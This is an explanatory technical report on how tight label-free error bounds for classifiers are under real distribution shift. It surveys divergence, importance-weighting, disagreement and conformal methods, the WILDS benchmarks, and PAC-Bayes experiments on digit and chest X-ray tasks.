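# How tight are label-free error bounds for classifiers under real distribution shift?

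## What a label-free error bound promises and how it is tested

A label-free error bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier will be wrong on new data, calculated without the correct answers for that data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as tissue patches into tumour or normal, or satellite photos into several dozen kinds of land use. Its developers train it on examples labelled with the correct category, then measure its error on other labelled examples that they kept back. That measurement is a good guide as long as the data stay the same, but it can mislead when the classifier is used somewhere else.

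The usual example is a diagnostic tool that one hospital builds and another adopts. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, list things that may differ between the two hospitals, including the chemicals and methods used to collect specimens and the patients' diets, surroundings and genes. Hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides in their normal work, but labelling them takes painstaking effort from expert pathologists (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*).

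The adopting hospital has labelled data from the old distribution, called the source, and unlabelled inputs from the new one, called the target. It wants to know the target error, the fraction of target examples that the classifier gets wrong. A label-free bound uses the source data and the target inputs to compute a number meant to exceed that fraction. If the hospital has decided in advance to tolerate errors on 10% of patches and the bound is 8%, it can use the classifier without paying a pathologist to label anything.

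### Why every bound rests on an assumption

Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 unlabelled patches at the new hospital and calls 4,000 of them tumour. Every call could be right, or every call could be wrong, with the 4,000 patches normal and the other 6,000 tumour. The patches and the source data are identical in both cases, so a method that sees only those must return the same error bound. The only bound that holds when every call is wrong is 100%. A method that must be right for every possible labelling can therefore never give a bound below 100%.

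In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) illustrate a case in which the true labels make every prediction wrong. They note that the classifier's accuracy would then be exactly 0%, which does not happen in practice. But ruling out this case already requires an assumption about the missing labels, and much more plausible pairs of labelings cause the same problem.

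In an invented example, a classifier labels tissue patches as tumour or normal, and every patch is either dark or pale. At the old hospital, the source of the labelled data, half of the patches are tumour. Tumour patches are dark 90% of the time and normal patches 30% of the time, so 60% of all patches are dark. The classifier calls every dark patch a tumour and is wrong on 20% of patches. At the new hospital, 84% of patches are dark. The new hospital may see more diseased tissue, so that 90% of its patches are tumour, while the share of dark patches within each tissue type stays the same. The classifier is then wrong on 12% of patches. Alternatively, the mix of dark and pale patches may have changed for some other reason, while the chance that a dark or pale patch is a tumour stays the same. The classifier is then wrong on 23%. The unlabelled patches fit both explanations equally well, even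 though the error falls under one and rises under the other.

Under label shift, the mix of categories changes while each category keeps its appearance. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a setting with two bell curves, any method that consistently estimates the error under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. It also proves that target accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions and the data together leave exactly one possibility for how the target inputs are labelled. This holds even when the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are known exactly, so collecting more unlabelled data does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional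 Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for methods that return a set of plausible labels. It constructs two targets with identical observable data, and any label-free rule that is safe on both has to return needlessly large sets on one of them.

In an earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what a learner needs to succeed on a target without target labels, and found that covariate shift is a rather weak assumption. They also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. This reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another, even when the learner cannot tell the two tasks apart using the training inputs.

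Covariate shift is a more useful assumption when combined with overlap, which requires every input possible in the target to be possible in the source as well. If a certain shade of stain never occurred at the old hospital, the old labels give no information about patches of that shade, even if the biology is the same. Under both assumptions, the target error can in principle be recovered by weighting each source mistake by how much more often its input occurs in the target than in the source. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) explain this in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, but they call both assumptions strong and add that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. Unlabelled data can't show whether the labels kept their meaning, but they can provide evidence about overlap, which concerns only inputs. That check is hard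 for images with thousands of pixels.

Even when researchers can check an assumption, it may not hold. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for harmful shift in models that classify tabular data. The paper proves that the alarm's signal separates shifted from unshifted data if the shift is severe enough, but in the paper's estimates, none of the ten benchmarks met that condition. It makes no formal claim for moderate shifts. The alarm still worked well in the experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee those results.

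### The common form, and four ways to fill it in

Breitholtz and Johansson went through the literature and found that most bounds share one structure:

target error ≤ source error + measure of shift + sampling term (+ a term that needs target labels)

The source error is the classifier's measured error on source data. The measure of shift is how far the target inputs lie from the source inputs, which papers define differently. The sampling term accounts for estimating both quantities from finite samples. It shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the model. Neural networks are so flexible by classical measures that this term alone can push the bound above 1. Some bounds add the sampling term to the measure of shift. Others multiply the two, and in those bounds a large value of either amplifies the effect of the other.

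In the classical bounds, the term that needs target labels is the smallest total error, on source plus target, that any single classifier of the chosen type could reach. For simplicity, suppose that in both worlds the new hospital's patches look exactly like the old ones, so the measure of shift is zero. If the labels have kept their meaning and a good classifier exists, the label-dependent term is also close to zero. If the labels have flipped, every classifier is wrong on the target exactly where it was right on the source, so its two errors add up to 1 and the term equals 1. Everything else in the formula is the same in both worlds, so without target labels we can't use the bound to tell a harmless deployment from a disastrous one.

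Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, restates the classical bound and notes that its joint error term cannot generally be estimated without labels from the target. In the table of bounds in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), 16 of the 24 entries are marked as containing a term that cannot be estimated. Later bounds try to measure a change in labelling directly, but according to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), neither their measure of the change nor the resulting bound can be estimated. Perhaps as a result, few papers that derive a bound calculate its value. Breitholtz and Johansson observe that most authors instead use the formulas to guide the design of training methods.

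Anyone who wants a number must either assume the unknown term is small and drop it, or adopt an assumption under which it never appears. Four families of methods do this in different ways.

Divergence bounds add the source error to a measure of how well classifiers of a given type can tell source inputs from target inputs, or to a related distance. They usually also include a term that depends on labels, which the user must assume is small. The bounds grow with every visible change in the inputs, even changes that don't harm the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem in detectors that compare only inputs, which raise false alarms on benign shifts.

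Importance-weighting bounds multiply each source mistake by its importance weight, the ratio of that input's probability in the target to its probability in the source. Under covariate shift and overlap, the weighted error matches the target error on average, and the label-dependent term disappears. Outside constructed experiments, though, the weights have to be estimated.

Disagreement bounds use a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the deployed one on source data and disagree with it on target data. They assume that if the critic disagrees with the deployed classifier on only a few target examples, the true labels also disagree with it on only a few.

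Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This rate is called the coverage. The guarantee requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would change nothing. Han and colleagues list the extensions to shifted data, each with its own assumption about how source and target are related. Conformal prediction is relevant here because it bounds a miss rate, where a miss is a true label left out of the set.

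### Scoring a bound

A researcher who knows the true target error can check a bound against it. The bound is valid on a given shift if it is at or above that error. Its validity rate is the share of tested shifts on which it is valid. Some papers call this share "coverage", but this report uses that word only for conformal prediction.

The theorem behind a bound normally allows a small probability of failure, often written δ, for unlucky samples. A method with δ set at 5% can fail on one shift in twenty and still be consistent with its theorem. If it fails on one in four, the cause is probably not unlucky samples but an assumption that does not hold.

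An error bound of 1 is valid for every classifier under every shift, so a method that always returned 1 would have a perfect validity rate. Han and colleagues similarly observe that a conformal rule that returns every possible label covers every category without observing any target labels. Evaluating a method therefore requires a second score, the gap, which is the distance between the bound and the true target error. The mean gap is the average absolute gap over a collection of shifts.

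A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because it excludes no possible error rate. A bound below 1 but above the error rate of random guessing is uninformative. With two categories, for example, a bound of 0.6 doesn't show that the classifier beats a coin flip. The width of this range depends on the task. With 62 categories, uniform guessing is wrong about 98% of the time, so a bound of 0.9 shows that the classifier beats guessing, though it is too weak to justify deployment. A vacuous bound can still be correct, since the error rate is 1 when every prediction is wrong.

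A method that always outputs an error bound of 1 is always valid but useless, so a validity rate should be reported with the gap between the bound and the true error. A mean absolute gap is also misleading without a validity rate, because it ignores whether the bound is above or below the true error. Suppose one method's bound is always five points above the true error, while another's is five points above it half the time and five points below it the other half. Both have a mean absolute gap of 0.05, but the second understates the error half the time, so a hospital should not treat them alike.

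A method whose results fall on both sides of the true error is probably an estimate, not a bound. A well-known example is Average Thresholded Confidence, from Garg and colleagues, which uses the confidence score a neural network attaches to each prediction. The method picks a cut-off so that the share of source examples scoring below it equals the classifier's source error. If that error is 20%, then 20% of source examples score below the cut-off. The method then reports the share of target examples below the same cut-off as the target error, so if 31% fall below it, the estimated error is 31%. Across a wide range of shifts, its estimates were two to four times closer to the true error than earlier ones. But an estimate is meant to be right on average, and one whose errors scatter evenly around the truth will be too optimistic about half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg found a worse pattern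 when they plotted three estimates, including this one, against true accuracy. The estimates usually overstated accuracy, and they overstated it more when the classifier was less accurate.

Users ultimately need a bound tight enough to act on, meaning one that falls below a preset error limit when the true error does. This depends on the limit as well as on the gap between the bound and the true error. If the hospital tolerates 20% error and the true error is 12%, a bound of 18% lets it proceed, but a bound of 25% does not, although both are valid.

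### Benchmarks with hidden labels

Scoring a bound requires the true target error, which a user in deployment does not have. Researchers therefore use target data that is already labelled. They give the method the inputs without the labels, compute the bound, and only then use the labels to compute the true error. Each pairing of a classifier with a shift yields one trial.

The main source of such data from real applications is WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled with experts in each field. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and the official split reserves some domains for testing. Four of the datasets are relevant here.

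Camelyon17 consists of about 456,000 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour. The test hospital does not appear in training. Standard models scored 93.2% on hospitals seen in training and 70.3% on the test hospital.

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use. Models train on images taken before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards, across five world regions. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for models whose training data included some of the later images.

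iWildCam contains some 203,000 photos from 323 camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The model must name one of 182 animal species, at cameras it has never seen.

CivilComments is the only text dataset of the four. It contains 448,000 online comments, each labeled as toxic or not and marked with any of eight demographic identities it mentions. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%.

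The drops show roughly how severe the shifts are, but the figures for FMoW and CivilComments are for the worst-performing group, so they are not target errors as defined above. A bound on average error can hold even when error is much higher for one region or group.

The four datasets also differ in which assumptions are plausible. For Camelyon17, earlier work suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals. Staining does not change whether tissue is cancerous, so covariate shift is plausible, but overlap is doubtful if the new hospital's colours never appeared in the training data. In CivilComments, the test groups already appear in the training data in different proportions, so overlap is much more plausible. In iWildCam, the relative frequency of the animals also changes between cameras. A blurred brown shape that was probably one species at an old site may more likely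 be another at a new one, which violates covariate shift.

In 2021 Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples, separate from the labelled test sets, to eight of the ten datasets. These include inputs from the target for Camelyon17 and FMoW, but only inputs from other cameras for iWildCam and other comments for CivilComments. Anyone testing a bound on those last two must therefore use the inputs from the labelled test set without their labels.

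Koh and colleagues deliberately limited WILDS to datasets on which the shift clearly hurt standard models, leaving out several real shifts that did little damage. This makes the collection a hard test of validity, because a method that just repeated the source error would fail on it. It is a weaker test of whether a bound stays low when a shift does little harm, which is when a user would want to act on the bound.

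The shifts in WILDS are natural, arising in data collection from a new hospital, camera or year. Much of the older evidence comes from artificial shifts, in which researchers alter the inputs themselves, for instance by adding noise to photos or colouring handwritten digits. Researchers can produce any number of these shifts at any strength, but they are an easier test for error bounds because the labels keep their meaning. A blurred photo of a dog is still labelled "dog". Under a natural shift, the meaning of the labels may change, and unlabelled data can't confirm that it hasn't. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic shifts need not carry over to real ones, citing work in which models withstood image corruptions but failed when the dataset changed.

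## Divergence bounds on digit images and chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson computed divergence bounds for neural networks on two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays. The weaknesses of the older formula explain most of their results.

### The classical bound

The standard version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two categories:

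target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + sampling term + λ

The inequality holds for every classifier in a collection fixed in advance, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of one architecture. Any two classifiers in the collection disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. Its definition uses no labels, and it lies between 0 and 2, so the half that enters the formula lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the label-dependent joint error described earlier, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any classifier in the collection achieves.

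To prove the bound, let h be the deployed classifier and h* the best joint classifier. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

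The argument involves only one pair of classifiers, h and h*, but h* is unknown, so the formula uses the worst pair in the whole collection. The joint error λ also loosens the bound. If nothing has shifted and the deployed classifier is the best in its collection, with an error of 5%, the divergence is zero and λ is 5% + 5% = 10%. The bound is then 15%, three times the true error, before adding the sampling term.

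That sampling term is 4·√((2d·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the collection can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers of VC dimension 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. They said this was far too little data for the bound to be meaningful. With m at 5,000 and δ at 5%, the sampling term alone is about 9.7, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type. These were small linear models, and for common kinds of neural network the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers.

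The divergence is instead hard to compute, because finding the worst pair means searching the whole collection. That search is infeasible for neural networks and hard even for linear classifiers. The usual workaround is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its error rate into a distance, with fewer errors meaning a greater distance. But a better classifier may exist, so this distance can be too small, and the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this about their own estimate.

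They pointed out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would have little need to transfer a classifier from the source. For the reviews, they judged λ small enough to ignore.

An earlier paper by the same group gives a feel for the sizes involved on a natural shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, took a program that labels words with their part of speech, trained it on text from the Wall Street Journal, and applied it to biomedical abstracts. The estimated distance between the two kinds of text was 1.796 out of a possible 2, which means that a simple classifier could tell them apart with about 5% errors. The tagger was wrong on 25.3% of the biomedical words. In that version of the formula the distance enters in full, so a bound built on it would have been above 1.7 for a tagger that got about three quarters of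 the words right. (The comparison is rough, since the theorem covers two categories and the tagger chooses among many.)

Compressing the inputs at random lowered the distance to 0.223 but raised the tagging error to 56.1%, because it discarded information the tagger needed. A representation designed to align the two kinds of text had almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error of 21.6%. The distance alone is therefore a poor guide to the error, and the formula needs its other terms.

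### Twenty-five bounds, none of them computed

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds published between 2007 and 2021. They checked whether each bound contained a term that requires target labels to estimate, whether it could be computed for a neural network in reasonable time, and whether the paper that proposed it had computed the whole bound. None of the papers had, though some had computed individual terms, generally for simpler models.

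Even assuming covariate shift and overlap, 22 of the 25 bounds contain a term that can't be estimated, usually λ or a variant of it. Overlap in principle allows λ to be approximated by reweighting the source data, but this requires finding the best joint classifier, and putting an upper limit on that classifier's error is the same problem as the original one. Breitholtz and Johansson also judged 16 of the bounds intractable for neural networks, mostly because of the search over classifiers. Some newer bounds restrict the search to a promising subset, which is itself hard to find.

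Three of the 25 bounds had no unobservable term, but only one of them was usable. The other two measure the network's flexibility with quantities that nobody can compute for neural networks, and replacing those quantities with the VC dimension again gives a vacuous result.

So Breitholtz and Johansson built their own versions. They kept the measures of shift from the two bounds whose flexibility terms can't be computed, and replaced those terms using PAC-Bayes, a different way of accounting for flexibility. For completeness, they added a fourth bound that does have an unobservable term. Two of the four, the importance-weighted and multiplicative bounds, use importance weights. The other two are divergence bounds, one called additive (Add) and one that uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

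### PAC-Bayes bounds and priors learned from data

A VC bound depends on everything the network could have learned. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training actually moved it. The method works with probability distributions over network weights: a prior, fixed without looking at the data on which the bound will be computed, and a posterior, which comes out of training. The guarantee is about the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior. In the version that Breitholtz and Johansson use, with no shift, it reads:

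average true error ≤ (1/γ) · average error on the sample + (KL + log(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

m is the number of labelled examples, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. A γ near 1 barely inflates the sample error but makes the second part very large. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If both are bell curves with the same variance, centred on two sets of weights, KL is the squared distance between those weights divided by twice the variance.

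The bound depends heavily on KL, as a hypothetical example shows. With 50,000 examples, a sample error of 3%, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a KL of 100,000 gives a bound of 0.06 + 4.0, which is useless. A KL of 1,000 gives 0.06 + 0.04, or 10%.

Ordinary training gives something like the first case, because the weights are far from any uninformed starting point after only a few epochs (passes through the data). The remedy is to let some of the data choose the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson follow a recipe from Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*:

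1. Split the labelled source data at random, setting aside a fraction α.
2. Train a network on that fraction for one epoch, and centre the prior on the weights it has reached.
3. Continue training the same network on all the source data, here for five epochs, and centre the posterior on the final weights.
4. Compute the bound using only the data that played no part in choosing the prior.

The result is still a valid bound, because the theorem requires only that the prior not depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound, while the posterior may depend on all the data. However, a large α leaves fewer examples for the last step.

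Dziugaite and colleagues showed that using data to choose the prior can turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports error bounds for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten categories, with no distribution shift. The bound was 58.2% with a prior chosen without data and 16.6% with one chosen using data.

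The same paper objects that if a bound with a data-dependent prior is hardly better than what a plain held-out test proves about the prior network, it explains nothing about why neural networks generalise. This is a serious problem for a theorist but a minor one for a hospital, which needs a number it can trust rather than an explanation. A good data-dependent prior makes the source half of the formula close to an ordinary held-out error measurement, which a classifier's developers already have, but the shift terms still have to be dealt with.

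### The additive and MMD bounds

The additive bound, which Germain and colleagues published in 2013, starts from an identity that holds for two categories. Two networks drawn at random from the posterior disagree on an image exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The average error is therefore the rate at which both are wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree.

Suppose that the two classifiers disagree on 6% of source images and are both wrong on 2%, so their average error is 5%. On the target they disagree on 10%, which we can measure without labels and which adds two points to the average error. But we need labels to tell whether they are both wrong more often than before. If that rate is still 2%, the average target error is 7%. If it has risen to 30%, the average target error is 35%.

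The bound puts these pieces together:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · change in disagreement + sampling term + change in the both-wrong rate

The full theorem also has a small constant and multipliers slightly above 1 on the first two terms. Moving the multipliers closer to 1 makes the sampling term larger. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) points out that this kind of disagreement is an average over the posterior, so computing it doesn't require a search for the worst pair of classifiers, as the classical divergence does. However, the change in the both-wrong rate plays the same role as λ and also needs target labels.

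The MMD bound avoids a label-dependent term by making a further assumption:

target error ≤ (1/γ) · source error + PAC-Bayes term + MMD + estimation term

The MMD compares images pixel by pixel and does not use the network. Each pair of images gets a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source, plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between them. It is zero when the two sets of images follow the same distribution. The estimation term covers the error from using finite samples, and is only about 0.04 with 50,000 images each from the source and target.

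The extra assumption is that the network's error rate varies smoothly enough across images for the similarity score to capture it. Otherwise, errors might concentrate on a kind of image that has become more common while the MMD stays small. Breitholtz and Johansson note that nobody can test this assumption without overlap, and they compare it to assuming that λ is small. The assumption is more plausible when there is reason to think the underlying function is smooth.

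### The digit and X-ray tasks

The digit task uses MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which blends such digits with patches of photographs. Breitholtz and Johansson mixed the two in proportions that depend on the digit. For zeros, the source received 11/12 of the MNIST images and 1/12 of the MNIST-M images. With each following digit, the MNIST share fell by 1/12 and the MNIST-M share rose by 1/12, reaching 2/12 and 10/12 for nines. The remaining images formed the target. The classifier only had to predict whether a digit was between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9.

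The X-ray task used two public collections, CheXpert with 224,316 labelled images and ChestX-ray14 with 112,120. The source was CheXpert plus 20% of ChestX-ray14, and the target was the other 80% of ChestX-ray14 (89,696 images). Breitholtz and Johansson kept only the six labels that occur in both collections and counted uncertain labels as positive. The task was to separate images labelled "No Finding" from the rest.

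In both cases, the rarest kind of target image is about 11 times as common in the target as in the source, which matters mostly for the two bounds that use importance weights.

They trained three networks of very different sizes: a version of LeNet-5, a small image network; a fully connected network; and the much deeper ResNet50. They ran nearly all experiments with five random seeds. For each bound, they tried a grid of values for the free parameters and kept the best one, lowering δ to account for the number of values tried. They used the target labels to compute the unobservable term in the additive bound, which is possible only in a study.

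### What the bounds came to

Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson attribute much of this to the sampling terms, particularly in the bounds that multiply them by a measure of shift.

Data-dependent priors made the bounds much tighter, and some were no longer vacuous. But both tasks are binary, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 is still uninformative. The paper plots the bounds without giving their values and does not check them against an error limit fixed in advance. It concludes that a tight, computable bound is possible in this setting, but bases this conclusion on the importance-weighted bound.

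The additive bound was the tightest of the four on both tasks, slightly ahead of the importance-weighted bound, but it used target labels to measure the change in the both-wrong rate. This term matters more as the rest of the method improves. A good prior makes the KL term small, and a narrow posterior makes the randomly drawn networks nearly identical, so they seldom disagree on any image, source or target. Neural networks usually have low source error as well. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that the change in the both-wrong rate might then dominate the bound. A hospital that left this term out would get a low estimate even if the drawn networks had all started making the same mistakes.

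The MMD bound failed, and better training cannot fix it. At first, most of the bound came from the distance between source and target pixels, which is large and stays the same whatever the network learns. A network that classified every new image correctly would get the same MMD term as one that misclassified them all. Measuring the distance between the network's internal representations of the images could help, because training can bring these closer together. But covariate shift in the pixels does not guarantee covariate shift in the representation, so the bound would again include an unobservable term.

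Breitholtz and Johansson also tested whether a bound could be used to decide when to stop training, but the bounds were lowest at a different point from the best target performance, because KL keeps growing as the weights move away from the prior. There was some evidence that the bounds were lower for architectures that did better on the target, which would make them useful for choosing between models, but they considered it inconclusive. In a small experiment with one seed, they trained ResNet50 on larger X-ray images. The true error seemed to fall as image size increased, but the bound did not consistently fall with it.

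### How favourable the test was

Breitholtz and Johansson deliberately chose an easy setting, reasoning that a bound that is vacuous there is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. Covariate shift and overlap hold by construction, because every kind of image in the target also appears, with labels, in the source.

The X-ray problem is easier than its name suggests because the source contains a random fifth of ChestX-ray14, about 22,400 labelled images from the same collection as the target. If the researchers had kept those images out of training and counted the network's mistakes on them, they could have estimated the target error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, without needing a bound. A hospital that adopts a classifier from elsewhere normally has no such images, and if it did, it would have little need for a label-free guarantee.

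Real shifts can easily break overlap. Breitholtz and Johansson mention a popular benchmark in which a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers has to read handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs pixel by pixel. They also cite a proof that overlap vanishes in high dimensions even for two bell curves whose centres differ only slightly. They suggest the MMD bound for cases where overlap fails because it doesn't formally need overlap, though it does need a smoothness assumption. Most of their experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels, which is tiny for an X-ray and leaves out detail that a radiologist would use.

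Another limitation is that the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior, while a hospital would install a single network. In *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) measured a closely related quantity, the difference between the average error of the random draws and the error of the network at the centre of the distribution. Summed over source and target, this difference averaged 0.007 across more than 4,000 experiments. The gap was therefore usually small, but checking it on a particular target requires labels.

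### Tests of the separate terms

Sicilia and colleagues extended the PAC-Bayes approach to more than two categories and trained over 12,000 models on digits, drawings and photographs of objects, product reviews, and text labelled with the relations between sentences. These data cover a much wider range of shifts than the two mixtures. But the researchers tested the terms of their bound separately and did not compare the whole bound with the target error, so their study can't show how often the bound would have been vacuous.

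They checked the divergence by asking whether it ranks shifts correctly, that is, whether a larger divergence goes with a larger difference between source and target error. They compared the classical version with one that fixes the deployed classifier and searches only for its worst partner. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, came out as follows:

| Data | Classical divergence | Divergence for the deployed classifier |
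|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Objects (drawings and photographs) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Product reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Relations between sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Both beat a general-purpose statistic for detecting shift, which reached 0.29 on all the data. On images, though, the relation was weak, and holding the deployed classifier fixed made it weaker for the object pictures. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which studies models that base their predictions on concepts people can name, reports a much stronger correlation, above 0.9, between the actual error and the estimated divergence between the auxiliary training data and the target. The divergence is therefore a useful warning signal in that setting. But even a perfect correlation would only show which of two shifts is worse, and a user who has to stay below 10% error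 needs to know the error under each.

Sicilia and colleagues also used target labels to study a version of λ defined on the samples themselves. It was often close to zero, and most of the values above about 0.3 came from text, which gives some support to assuming that λ is small. But a flexible network can fit the source and target samples at once almost regardless of how they are labelled, so a small value of this λ doesn't show that the labels mean the same thing in both. The same flexibility lets two networks agree on the source and disagree on the target, which makes the divergence large. A richer collection of classifiers therefore tends to move the looseness from λ to the divergence.

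Something similar happens when developers train a classifier to make the divergence small. In Sicilia and colleagues' digit experiments, a popular method for this reduced the divergence less than expected. Solutions that kept λ small needed a lot of data, and constraining them to lower the divergence worked against this. Stavropoulos notes that reweighting the source to resemble the target can also increase λ without limit. Since users can't see λ, the bound may look better while the guarantee gets worse.

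*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a complete bound alongside the true error, but for forecasting electricity load rather than classification. The baseline bound assumes that the data distribution is known and uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It became infinite beyond a moderate shift. The paper's own bound stayed finite for every shift tested, but those shifts were artificial.

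*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes worst-case divergence bounds as intractable without strong assumptions about what can be observed. *ODD* (2025) notes that such bounds usually can't be used to get the target error because the divergence is hard to estimate. It builds instead on the disagreement bound, which replaces the search over all pairs with training a single critic.

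### Attempts to shrink or replace the joint error

Theorists are still working on λ, which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls "widely recognized as loose and non-estimable". One alternative is to measure the change in labelling directly. The usual definition of that change compares the probability of each label for the same input under both distributions, so it is meaningless for inputs that occur in only one of them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* offers a definition that works even when the distributions don't overlap and can be estimated from samples, but it still requires target labels.

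Stavropoulos instead tries to reduce the terms added to λ. For a classifier trained to be as accurate as possible on the source, the classical bound is the sum of the best achievable source error, λ and a divergence. He shows that the best achievable source error can be dropped from the bound if developers train for a property called multiaccuracy. The corresponding quantity under shift can be computed without target labels. For each other classifier in the collection, it is based on how often the deployed classifier disagrees with that classifier on the target, compared with how often that classifier is wrong on the source. If the disagreement is not much larger than the source error for any of these classifiers, the deployed classifier's target error is at most slightly above λ.

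In the earlier example with no shift and a best possible error of 5%, this lowers the bound from 15% to 10%. The remaining 10% is λ, which Stavropoulos describes as unavoidable in the worst case. The result is purely theoretical, with no experiments on neural networks.

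## Importance-weighted bounds, with known and with estimated weights

Importance weighting replaces the divergence bounds' measure of shift with a weight on each mistake the classifier makes on labelled source data.

### The reweighting identity

Let S(x) and T(x) be the probabilities of an input x in the source and in the target, and let err(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong on x. The importance weight is w(x) = T(x)/S(x). Summing over all inputs gives

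target error = Σ T(x) · err(x) = Σ S(x) · w(x) · err(x) = weighted source error

Covariate shift is needed because err(x) has to be the same in both distributions. Overlap is needed because an input with S(x) = 0 has no weight and would drop out of the sum, along with any mistakes the classifier makes on it.

In the earlier example of dark and pale tissue patches, 60% of patches at the old hospital are dark, and the classifier is wrong on 25% of the dark patches and 12.5% of the pale ones. At the new hospital 84% are dark, so a dark patch has weight 0.84/0.6 = 1.4 and a pale patch has weight 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. The weighted error is 0.6 × 1.4 × 25% + 0.4 × 0.4 × 12.5% = 23%, which is the true error at the new hospital under covariate shift. If instead the only change is that the new hospital sees more tumours, the true error is 12%, and the weighted error is almost twice as high.

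The true weights always average 1 over the source (here, 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1), which provides a useful check on estimated weights.

### Two bounds built on the weights

The identity concerns whole distributions, and a bound computed from a sample needs a sampling term as well. Breitholtz and Johansson adapted the PAC-Bayes bound described earlier. Its theorem only covers losses between 0 and 1, whereas a weighted mistake can cost as much as β, the largest weight. They therefore divided every weighted mistake by β, applied the theorem, and multiplied the result by β again:

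target error ≤ (1/γ) · weighted source error + β · (KL + log(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

The division and multiplication by β cancel in the error term, but the sampling term was never divided by β, so it keeps that factor. Intuitively, a source example with weight 11 stands in for 11 target examples, so one lucky or unlucky draw moves the result 11 times as far as an example with weight 1 would.

Suppose the weighted error is 0.2, β is 11, m is 172,000 and δ is 0.05. If KL, the distance between the trained network and its prior, is 500, the best choice of γ is about 0.78 and the bound is 0.35. If KL is 10,000, the best bound is about 1.66, which is vacuous. Without any shift, β would be 1 and the bounds for the same two networks would be 0.24 and 0.42, so the second bound is vacuous only because of the weights.

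A developer who has labelled source data that played no part in training can avoid KL altogether. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a bound for one classifier chosen in advance:

target error ≤ weighted source error + 2β · log(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 · E[w²] · log(1/δ) / m)

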